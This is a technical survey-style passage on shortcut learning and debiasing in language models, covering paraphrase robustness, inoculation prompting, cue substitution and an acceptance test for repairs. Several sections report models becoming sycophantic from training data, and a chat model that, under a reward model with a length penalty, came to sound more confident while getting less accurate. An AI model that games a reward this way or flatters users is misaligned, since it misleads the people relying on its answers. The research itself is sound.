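In the training prompts as described, the user always preferred a wrong answer, which could teach a model to oppose suggestions. The test can't rule this out, because its suggestions were wrong too. But on average, the models still followed wrong suggestions more often than they would have by ignoring suggestions altogether. If Gemma 3 27B ignored them and spread its errors evenly over the three wrong options, it would avoid a random wrong suggestion about 94% of the time, compared with 79.5% after response training. For Gemini, the figures are about 96% and 89.2%.

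### New phrasings of an instruction

Developers can't delete an instruction the way they can delete a suggestion, because the instruction specifies the task. They can only vary its wording and train the model to give the same answer each time.

In *Evaluating the Zero-shot Robustness of Instruction-tuned Language Models*, Sun, Shaib and Wallace (2023) measured how much unfamiliar wording affects model performance. They had NLP researchers write 319 new instructions for tasks in MMLU and BIG-bench Lite, a varied set of shorter tests. They then tested five instruction-tuned models, with 3 to 13 billion parameters, on the tasks using both the new instructions and instructions from the models' training data.

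Accuracy averaged over four groups of tasks was 2.2 to 5.6 points lower with the new instructions, depending on the model. The largest drop was on multi-class classification, where Alpaca 7B's accuracy fell from 32.1% to 16.4%. On seven BIG-bench tasks, Flan-T5 11B did better with a familiar instruction for the wrong task than with a new instruction for the right one.

To reduce the gap, Sun and colleagues had GPT-4 paraphrase a small sample of training instructions. They compared fine-tuning all the weights on these paraphrases with training only a soft prompt, a set of adjustable vectors placed before the input. They also tried adding a loss that penalises differences between the model's output probabilities for an instruction and its paraphrase. The table shows accuracy on BIG-bench Lite, first with familiar instructions and then with new ones.

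| Training on paraphrases | Flan-T5 3B | Alpaca 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.1 / 51.9 | 47.6 / 42.9 |
| All weights | 48.2 / 42.3 | 44.4 / 42.1 |
| All weights, with similarity loss | 47.7 / 43.1 | 45.6 / 42.8 |
| Soft prompt | 55.9 / 52.1 | 47.5 / 43.0 |
| Soft prompt, with similarity loss | 55.9 / 53.7 | 47.9 / 46.6 |

The soft prompt with the similarity loss closed about half of the gap for Flan-T5 and almost three quarters for Alpaca. Fine-tuning all the weights lowered accuracy on familiar instructions too, so the paraphrases probably didn't cause the drop. More likely, the models forgot some of their earlier training while learning from a small sample.

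Later work found paraphrases more useful when the task stays the same. *PAFT* (Wei, Shu and colleagues, 2025) samples prompts from a synthetic set during fine-tuning and reports that the model also becomes robust to prompts outside the set. *RIFF* (2024) paraphrases the text to be classified instead of the instruction. This made classifiers more robust to rewording, but the same model paraphrased both the training and test text, so the gain may not extend to rewording by other writers.

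*Same Question, Different Words* (Fu and Barez, 2025) searches for changes to the model's internal representation that preserve the meaning but cause errors, instead of writing paraphrases. It then trains the model to answer correctly despite these changes. With the least favourable prompts, the model's win rate was only 0.5 to 4 points higher than with ordinary fine-tuning.

### New phrasings on new tasks

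A harder test changes the task as well as the wording. Sadrieh and Štefánik (2026), in *Prompt-Robust Language Models*, trained four Llama and Qwen models on 48 datasets, each with several prompt templates, then tested them on 11 datasets from other kinds of task. They scored the answers with ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap with a reference answer on a scale from 0 to 1.

For the two smallest models, using only one template in each training batch worked best. Compared with training on a single template per dataset, this raised Llama 3.2 1B's score on its worst template from 0.210 to 0.363 and Qwen3 0.6B's from 0.308 to 0.449. On Llama 3.1 8B, several methods that used multiple templates lowered the worst-template score. With every method, the gap between the best and worst template remained large, at 40% to 57% of performance.

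PPCL, a consistency loss, penalises differences between a model's output probabilities for two phrasings of the same prompt. On new examples of the training tasks, it made the two Llama models' outputs more similar across templates than any other method did. On new tasks this advantage disappeared, and Llama 3.2 1B's outputs varied more than with any other method that used several templates. CoIN, which instead brings the internal representations of equivalent prompts closer together, rarely did better than training on varied templates alone. Sadrieh and Štefánik did not tune CoIN's settings for their models, so tuning them might improve its results.

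Different phrasings can push the same model weight in opposite directions. This happened for 57% to 64% of the weights. Sadrieh (2026) tries to resolve these conflicts in a master's thesis, *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, by averaging only the gradients that have the same sign as the majority. If three phrasings give gradients of +3, +2 and −2 for a weight, the ordinary average is +1, but the average of the two positive gradients is +2.5.

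In models where training updated all the weights, this nearly halved the variation in scores for the same example across phrasings, with little loss of accuracy. On average, 54% of the variation came from particular combinations of phrasing and example, so a phrasing that works badly for one example may work well for another. Choosing the best phrasing overall would therefore leave much of the variation.

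### Asking for the unwanted behaviour during training

The methods described so far change the prompt but keep a good response as the target. Sometimes the responses demonstrate the shortcut, and correcting them would cost too much. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, leave such responses unchanged and add an instruction asking for the unwanted behaviour to each training prompt. They remove the instruction when they use the model.

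Suppose a model gives a biased response a probability of 0.4 without the instruction and 0.9 with it. As with the product of experts, the cross-entropy loss pulls the model towards that response with a strength of one minus its probability, which is 0.6 without the instruction and 0.1 with it. The instruction already makes the response likely, much as a bias-only model does, so training should do less to make the behaviour the model's default. This explanation is plausible but has not been proven.

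Wichers and colleagues tested the method on a spurious cue in restaurant reviews. They selected training reviews so that those mentioning ambiance always had a sentiment score of 3 or 4, and all others had 0, 1 or 2. Tags in the prompt listed the subjects each review mentioned. In the inoculation prompt, they told Llama 3 8B to give higher scores to reviews that mention ambiance. For the test, they reversed the correlation and removed this instruction from the prompt.

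The best of six inoculation prompts recovered most of the accuracy the model lost by training on the biased reviews. Specific instructions worked better than vague ones, and instructions about the wrong subject, such as food or shoe size, did much worse. Inoculation prompting also helped in a second experiment with food as the cue and no tags.

Because the test reversed the correlation, a model that had learned to lower its score for ambiance, rather than ignore it, would also have done well. The model probably didn't learn to lower its score by much, since even the best prompt did not fully match training on data without the correlation. A test in which ambiance is unrelated to sentiment would better distinguish the two behaviors.

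The developer has to know the cue and describe it well, and can check each candidate instruction by trying it on the model before training. On the reviews, the instructions that produced the strongest bias before training also tended to prevent it best, with a correlation of 0.90.

Small changes in wording can still undo the benefit. In another experiment, training Gemma 2B on maths conversations in which the user was always right made it sycophantic. Adding "Behave as if the above solution is correct" to the training prompts reduced the sycophancy. Replacing "behave" with "respond" made the instruction much less effective.

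### Treating several biases with one loss

*C2PO* (Feng, An and colleagues, 2025) uses a single preference loss to train models not to rely on social stereotypes, word overlap, answer position or length. For each of 15,388 prompts, GPT-4o writes one sound line of reasoning and one that uses a named shortcut to reach a wrong answer.

The model's score for a response is its average log-probability per token, multiplied by a constant. If Δ is the score of the sound response minus that of the biased one, the loss is

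−λ log σ(Δ) + (1 − λ) max(0, δ − Δ)²,

where λ balances the two terms and δ is the required margin. With λ = 0.5, δ = 2 and Δ = 1, the first term pushes the scores apart with a strength of only 0.13, while the second adds 1. The second term keeps working after the model has ranked the responses correctly and stops only at the margin.

The next table compares C2PO with other preference losses on Llama 2 13B and a 14-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, in that order. CPO stands for contrastive preference optimization. StereoSet and WinoBias test for social stereotypes and were not sources of training data.

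| Loss | MNLI | HANS | StereoSet | WinoBias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 67.2 / 37.9 | 57.9 / 51.2 | 41.8 / 33.4 | 50.7 / 49.2 |
| CPO | 84.1 / 65.1 | 85.7 / 96.9 | 64.0 / 60.1 | 49.9 / 50.0 |
| C2PO | 86.2 / 98.1 | 95.9 / 99.6 | 67.2 / 60.1 | 49.6 / 50.1 |

The HANS scores are weak evidence of how the models handle new wordings, because Feng and colleagues built the training data from HANS and MNLI. The 98.1% on MNLI is surprisingly high, since RoBERTa scored about 90% after training on the full dataset. It may mean that the test pairs closely resembled the training pairs. On the two stereotype tests, the only clear gain over CPO was 3.2 points for Llama 2 on StereoSet.

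In C2PO's training pairs, the rejected response is always the one with the shortcut, as in the rewritten pairs used to debias reward models, so C2PO could also teach the model to oppose the cue. Feng and colleagues write that the second term makes the model "over-correct", and warn that the model might refuse harmless questions that resemble a biased one. Their HANS results combine all the pairs into one score, so they don't show whether errors fall mainly on true entailments.

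## Checking for a shift to another cue

A higher score on misleading examples can hide three different results, which researchers often confuse:

| Result | Treated cue | Untreated cues |
|---|---|---|
| The old cue survives | Accuracy is still higher where it helps than where it misleads | No change |
| The old cue works in reverse | Accuracy is now higher where it misleads | No change |
| Another cue replaces it | Accuracy is about the same in both cases | The gap between helpful and misleading cases grows |

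More than one of these can happen in the same model. For example, a model may treat word overlap as a sign of non-entailment in the sentence patterns it was trained on, still treat it as a sign of entailment elsewhere, and rely more on negation than before.

### The acceptance test

The developer should write down the tests and the limits for passing them before training the repaired model:

1. Score the cases where the treated cue helps separately from those where it misleads. If accuracy falls on the first as much as it rises on the second, the repair has only moved the errors.
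2. Withhold some wordings and whole constructions from training, under every label.
3. Fix a list of untreated cues and measure reliance on each one before and after the repair. For NLI, the list could include negation and sentence length.
4. Train both the original and the repaired model with several random seeds.
5. Choose settings on one challenge set, and keep another with different constructions for a single final test.

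Suppose a developer has tried to stop an NLI model from relying on word overlap. The invented figures below show the model's accuracy in percent before and after the change, averaged over ten runs.

| Cue | Cue helps | Cue misleads | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap, constructions in the training data | 97 → 92 | 25 → 88 | 72 → 4 |
| Overlap, withheld constructions | 97 → 85 | 24 → 61 | 73 → 24 |
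| Negation (untreated) | 90 → 95 | 74 → 58 | 16 → 37 |
| Hypothesis length (untreated) | 86 → 86 | 82 → 81 | 4 → 5 |

The target score rises from 25% to 88%. On withheld constructions, average accuracy over the two kinds of case rises from 60.5% to 73%, so the repair partly carries over, but the model still uses the old cue. The model gets worse on negation, where average accuracy drops from 82% to 76.5% and the gap between the two kinds of case more than doubles. Accuracy on ordinary MNLI pairs might hardly change, because negation seldom misleads the model there.

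The developer should now add examples that break the negation cue and repeat the whole test, because the second repair could shift the model to a third cue. The one-point change for length may be due to chance. If the developer tests twenty untreated cues at a 5% significance level, about one will appear to change even if the repair affected none of them, so the developer should check any small change on new examples.

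The list cannot cover cues that nobody has thought of. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) points out that passing tests for known shortcuts does not show that a model uses features relevant to the task. Testing on text from other sources gives some protection, because an unknown cue may not predict the label there.

### Two planted cues in language models

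Nobody knows every cue in a real dataset, so directly testing whether a model shifts to another cue requires planting the cues. In *When and Why Does Bias Mitigation Work?*, Ravichander, Stacey and Rei (2023) fine-tuned BERT on six tasks, each with two planted cues, and applied bias mitigation to only the first cue. Three tasks used sequences of numbers and three used pairs of English sentences.

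In one task, BERT had to tell synonyms from antonyms in pairs such as "What the group hate most is the sickness" and "What the group hate most is the illness". The researchers created the first cue by replacing "hate" with "like" in entailed pairs and with "love" in the others. They created the second by adding openings such as "What we think", which matched within entailed pairs and differed within the others.

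They then measured how often BERT gave the answer that a cue suggested when the cue was unrelated to the correct label. A model that ignores the cue gives that answer 50% of the time. The table shows the percentages for the second, untreated cue, averaged over five seeds.

| Task | Ordinary training | Reweighting | Product of experts | Confidence regularisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compare first numbers | 53.4 | 59.0 | 60.3 | 58.7 |
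| Compare sums | 60.6 | 90.4 | 62.7 | 56.3 |
| Check whether sums are divisible | 68.7 | 99.5 | 99.2 | 76.0 |
| Synonyms and antonyms | 75.0 | 99.9 | 100.0 | 82.5 |
| Logic with "and" and "or" | 63.7 | 90.4 | 74.6 | 62.7 |
| Pronouns that require common sense | 72.7 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 65.2 |

Reweighting and product of experts lowered the figure for the first cue from between 85% and 99% to about 50%, as intended, but the figure for the second cue rose on all six tasks. Ravichander and colleagues write that debiasing "consistently" has this effect, although with confidence regularisation the second figure rose on only three tasks.

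Confidence regularisation also produced the other two results. On the pronoun task, reliance on the first cue persisted, at 68.3%. On synonyms and antonyms, the figure fell to 41.8%, while reliance on the second cue grew. The drop suggests that BERT had started to use the first cue in reverse, but these are averages without a measure of variation, so the reversal could be chance.

A test set without cues can miss the shift completely. After reweighting on the logic task, BERT scored 99.7% on examples with neither cue, but followed the second cue in 90.4% of examples that contained it. If the cue was wrong in half of those examples, BERT must have followed it in at least 80.8% of the misleading ones. The third part of the acceptance test therefore needs examples that contain the untreated cue.

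The shift was most complete on the two hardest tasks, divisibility and common sense. BERT scored about 50% on them without the cues, whatever the training method, so it had nothing else to rely on but the second cue. Even when the researchers planted only one cue and treated it, accuracy on these tasks stayed between 50% and 53%. A developer can avoid wasted effort by first checking whether the model can learn the task without the cues.

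As Ravichander and colleagues corrupted more labels in the synonym task, models trained with reweighting, product of experts or filtering relied more on the second cue. Filtering had the strongest effect because it removed every example that contained the first cue, leaving the second as the only shortcut.

Ravichander and colleagues report their main results for BERT and the same conclusions for DeBERTa-large. The planted cues were artificial, and no dataset had more than two, so the experiment shows that a shift can happen but not how often it does in ordinary data. There is still little evidence on language models with several shortcuts. *Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning* (2024), a survey of models that learn from examples in the prompt, lists coexisting shortcuts as a topic for future research. *MiMu* (2025), which proposes a method for handling several shortcuts in images and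 text, describes the effects of their interaction as unknown.

### Losing the support of a helpful cue

The best-known demonstration of shifting, *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* by Li and colleagues (2023), concerns images, not language. According to the summary in Alavi's *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026), it found that reducing an image classifier's reliance on one shortcut increased its reliance on another. UrbanCars, a dataset from the 2023 paper, has two shortcuts, the background and an object beside the car. Alavi tested a method on it that gives more weight to examples an earlier model got wrong. The method closed the accuracy gap for the background but widened the gap for the object to 16.4 points.

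Alavi also shows that accuracy on an untreated cue can fall even if the model gives that cue no more weight than before. In his simplified linear model, each feature adds a fixed amount to the correct label's score when it helps and subtracts the same amount when it misleads. The model is right if the total is above zero.

Suppose a model gives the robust feature a weight of 1, cue A 2 and cue B 1.5. Treating cue A lowers its weight to zero and doesn't change the other two.

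| Test cases | Before | After treating A |
|---|---|---|
| A misleads, B helps | 1 − 2 + 1.5 = 0.5, right | 1 + 1.5 = 2.5, right |
| A helps, B misleads | 1 + 2 − 1.5 = 1.5, right | 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, wrong |
| Both mislead | 1 − 2 − 1.5 = −2.5, wrong | 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, wrong |

The model now fails whenever B points to the wrong label, but only because A no longer outweighs B. The lowest total has risen from −2.5 to −0.5. Alavi proves that in this model, accuracy on the worst group never falls as a developer treats more cues.

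Image classifiers trained on real photographs behaved similarly. They had to tell water birds from land birds, with the background and a watermark as cues. Treating the background lowered accuracy from 97.3% to 93.5% on images where only the watermark was misleading, and treating the watermark lowered it from 91.9% to 86.2% on images where only the background was misleading. Accuracy on the worst group still rose from 66.5% to 93.4% with the background treated, 85.8% with the watermark treated, and 98.2% with both treated.

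The same can happen in NLI. "The dog is not running and the cat is asleep" entails "The dog is not running", but the word "not" is a cue for contradiction. Before the repair, full word overlap favours entailment and may outweigh that cue. After the repair, the model has to get the answer right without relying on overlap.

This may explain part of the rise that Ravichander and colleagues found. Ordinary BERT nearly always followed the first cue, so the second could seldom decide the answer when the two disagreed. A developer can test for this by changing the second cue in texts without the first and measuring how far the model's log-odds move. In the example above, switching B from helpful to misleading lowers the total by 3 points both before and after the repair. A larger drop after the repair would mean that the model had come to rely more on B. Either way, the new errors are real, and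 the developer has to treat B as well.

### Shifts in chat models

In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) looked for a shift to another cue while training the chat model Llama 3.2 3B to earn a high reward from a Skywork reward model. They subtracted up to 8 points of reward per 100 tokens to discourage long answers. The table shows averages over four seeds.

| Measure | No length penalty | Strongest penalty |
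|---|---|---|
| Answer length | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
| Confidence the model expresses (0 to 1) | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separates right from wrong answers (AUROC) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA | 56% | 41% |

Multiple-choice accuracy did not change, and sycophancy showed no clear change. Training without the penalty left confidence and TriviaQA accuracy unchanged, so the penalty caused the change in both.

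Lamparth and colleagues conclude that the pressure to earn reward shifted from making answers longer to making them sound more confident. The length penalty could also have made answers sound more confident directly, because expressing doubt takes words. Shorter answers may also leave less room to work out a fact. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that the penalty had harmful side effects than of what caused them.

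Scoring a fixed set of answers would not have revealed the problem. Lamparth and colleagues prove that a successful repair, an overcorrection and a shift can all produce the same scores on it, even if the true quality of every answer is known. The outcome also depends on which language model trains on the reward. The acceptance test for a reward model should therefore include a short training run or best-of-N selection, preferably with two different language models. Lamparth and colleagues recommend tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy in the resulting answers. None of the 30 published methods they surveyed came with enough evidence to rule out a shift.

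They also found an overcorrection that didn't show in the average. Local regression, one of the length corrections for reward models described earlier, reduced the average strength of the correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037 across five reward models. But when they compared answers to the same prompt, the four strongest reward models now favoured shorter answers. In three of them, this preference was stronger than the original correlation with length.

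Similar side effects occur with social stereotypes. *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?* (2025) applied four debiasing techniques to ten language models and measured racial, religious, gender and professional bias. Reducing one bias often worsened another or made the text less coherent. Stereotypes differ from cues that predict a training label, so these results support measuring untreated biases but provide little evidence about shortcuts in classifiers.

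### Encoding a cue and using it

Another way to check a repair is to examine the model's internal representations. Mendelson and Belinkov (2021), in *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible*, did this by training probes on BERT's representations. A probe is a small classifier, here a linear one, that predicts one property of the input from its representation, such as whether all the hypothesis words occur in the premise.

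They used compression to measure how easily the probe finds the property. Compression is the number of bits needed to transmit the answers without the representation, divided by the number needed with it. A compression of 1 means the representation doesn't help. The table shows some results for word overlap in models trained on MNLI.

| Model | Compression | Accuracy on misleading HANS overlap pairs |
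|---|---|---|
| BERT before fine-tuning | 1.9 | Not applicable |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 3.2 | 38.9% |
| Product of experts, TinyBERT | 3.6 | 63.5% |
| Confidence regularisation, briefly trained model | 4.6 | 53.2% |
| Focal loss, TinyBERT | 4.8 | 75.3% |

The focal loss reweights training examples, with a strength that developers can adjust. As Mendelson and Belinkov increased that strength, overlap became easier to extract from the model's representation.

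Every debiased model in this experiment relied on overlap less than ordinary BERT did but encoded it more accessibly. The pattern was not universal, since some debiased models trained on SNLI had lower compression than ordinary BERT. It is less certain that the most robust models encode the most bias, which is a stronger claim. Mendelson and Belinkov report seven correlations between robustness and compression, from −0.26 to 0.76. Each is based on only six to eight models, and none is significant at the 5% level on its own.

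A model can encode a cue without using it. Suppose a representation contains two numbers, one for word overlap and one for whether the people have the same roles in both sentences. If the final classifier gives overlap a weight of zero, a probe can still recover the overlap number perfectly, but changing that number never changes the answer. A model may need to represent overlap to avoid errors from relying on it. In a product of experts, for example, the main model can lower the loss by detecting when the bias-only model is likely to be wrong.

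A probe therefore cannot show that the model still uses the old cue to make decisions. Showing that requires changing the cue while keeping everything else the same. A cue that a probe can detect could still matter later, because models tend to rely on features they can extract easily. Further fine-tuning on biased data might bring the shortcut back quickly, though Mendelson and Belinkov did not test this.

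In *Feature-Level Debiased Natural Language Understanding* (2022), the existing debiasing methods again made several cues easier to extract, while a new method called DCT made them harder to extract. DCT is useful if the aim is to remove the information, but the acceptance test should still be based on the model's answers.

### Variation between random seeds

McCoy and colleagues trained 100 copies of BERT on MNLI, changing only the random seed. Any two copies gave the same answer to 93.1% of ordinary pairs on average. But on HANS pairs that swap the subject and object, the copies' accuracy ranged from 0% to 66%.

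The standard deviation on the misleading HANS pairs was about 12 points for lexical overlap, 4 for constituents and 2 for subsequences. If the repaired model varies as much as the original, the difference between their averages has a 95% margin of

1.96 × s × √(2/n),

where s is the standard deviation and n is the number of runs of each model. The table shows the margin in percentage points.

| Runs of each model | Lexical overlap | Constituent | Subsequence |
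|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33 | 11 | 6 |
| 5 | 15 | 5 | 2 |
| 10 | 11 | 4 | 2 |
| 20 | 7 | 2 | 1 |

A five-point gain on lexical overlap is therefore weak evidence with five runs of each model, and reducing the margin of error to five points takes about 45 runs of each. The same gain in the overall HANS score is easier to establish, because averaging over all the categories removes much of the variation. In *Feature-Level Debiased Natural Language Understanding*, ordinary BERT's overall score was 61.2%, with a spread of only 1.2 points. A developer with few runs can report the overall score with some confidence, but should be cautious about claims for a single construction.

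The average may also describe few individual models. According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), the 100 copies fall into two groups, one that follows word overlap and one that makes some use of syntax. Earlier work had found that the two groups lie in separate regions of low loss. A repair could therefore raise the average by moving more runs into the better group without improving the rest, which a plot of every run would show.

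The developer will release only one of these models, so that model has to pass the test itself. Choosing it by its score on the final test would make that score misleading. If scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 12, the best of ten ordinary runs will score about 18 points above the average, which could be mistaken for the effect of a repair.

Choosing the settings on the final test causes the same problem, as Clark and colleagues acknowledged about their entropy penalty. *Are Bias Mitigation Techniques for Deep Learning Effective?* (2021) found that the results of debiasing image classifiers depended strongly on the data used for tuning. Min and colleagues avoided part of the problem by not tuning any settings on the MNLI examples they used for testing. Their experiment with swapped subjects and objects also meets most of the other conditions of the acceptance test.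 The only thing missing is a measurement of an unrelated cue, such as negation, before and after.
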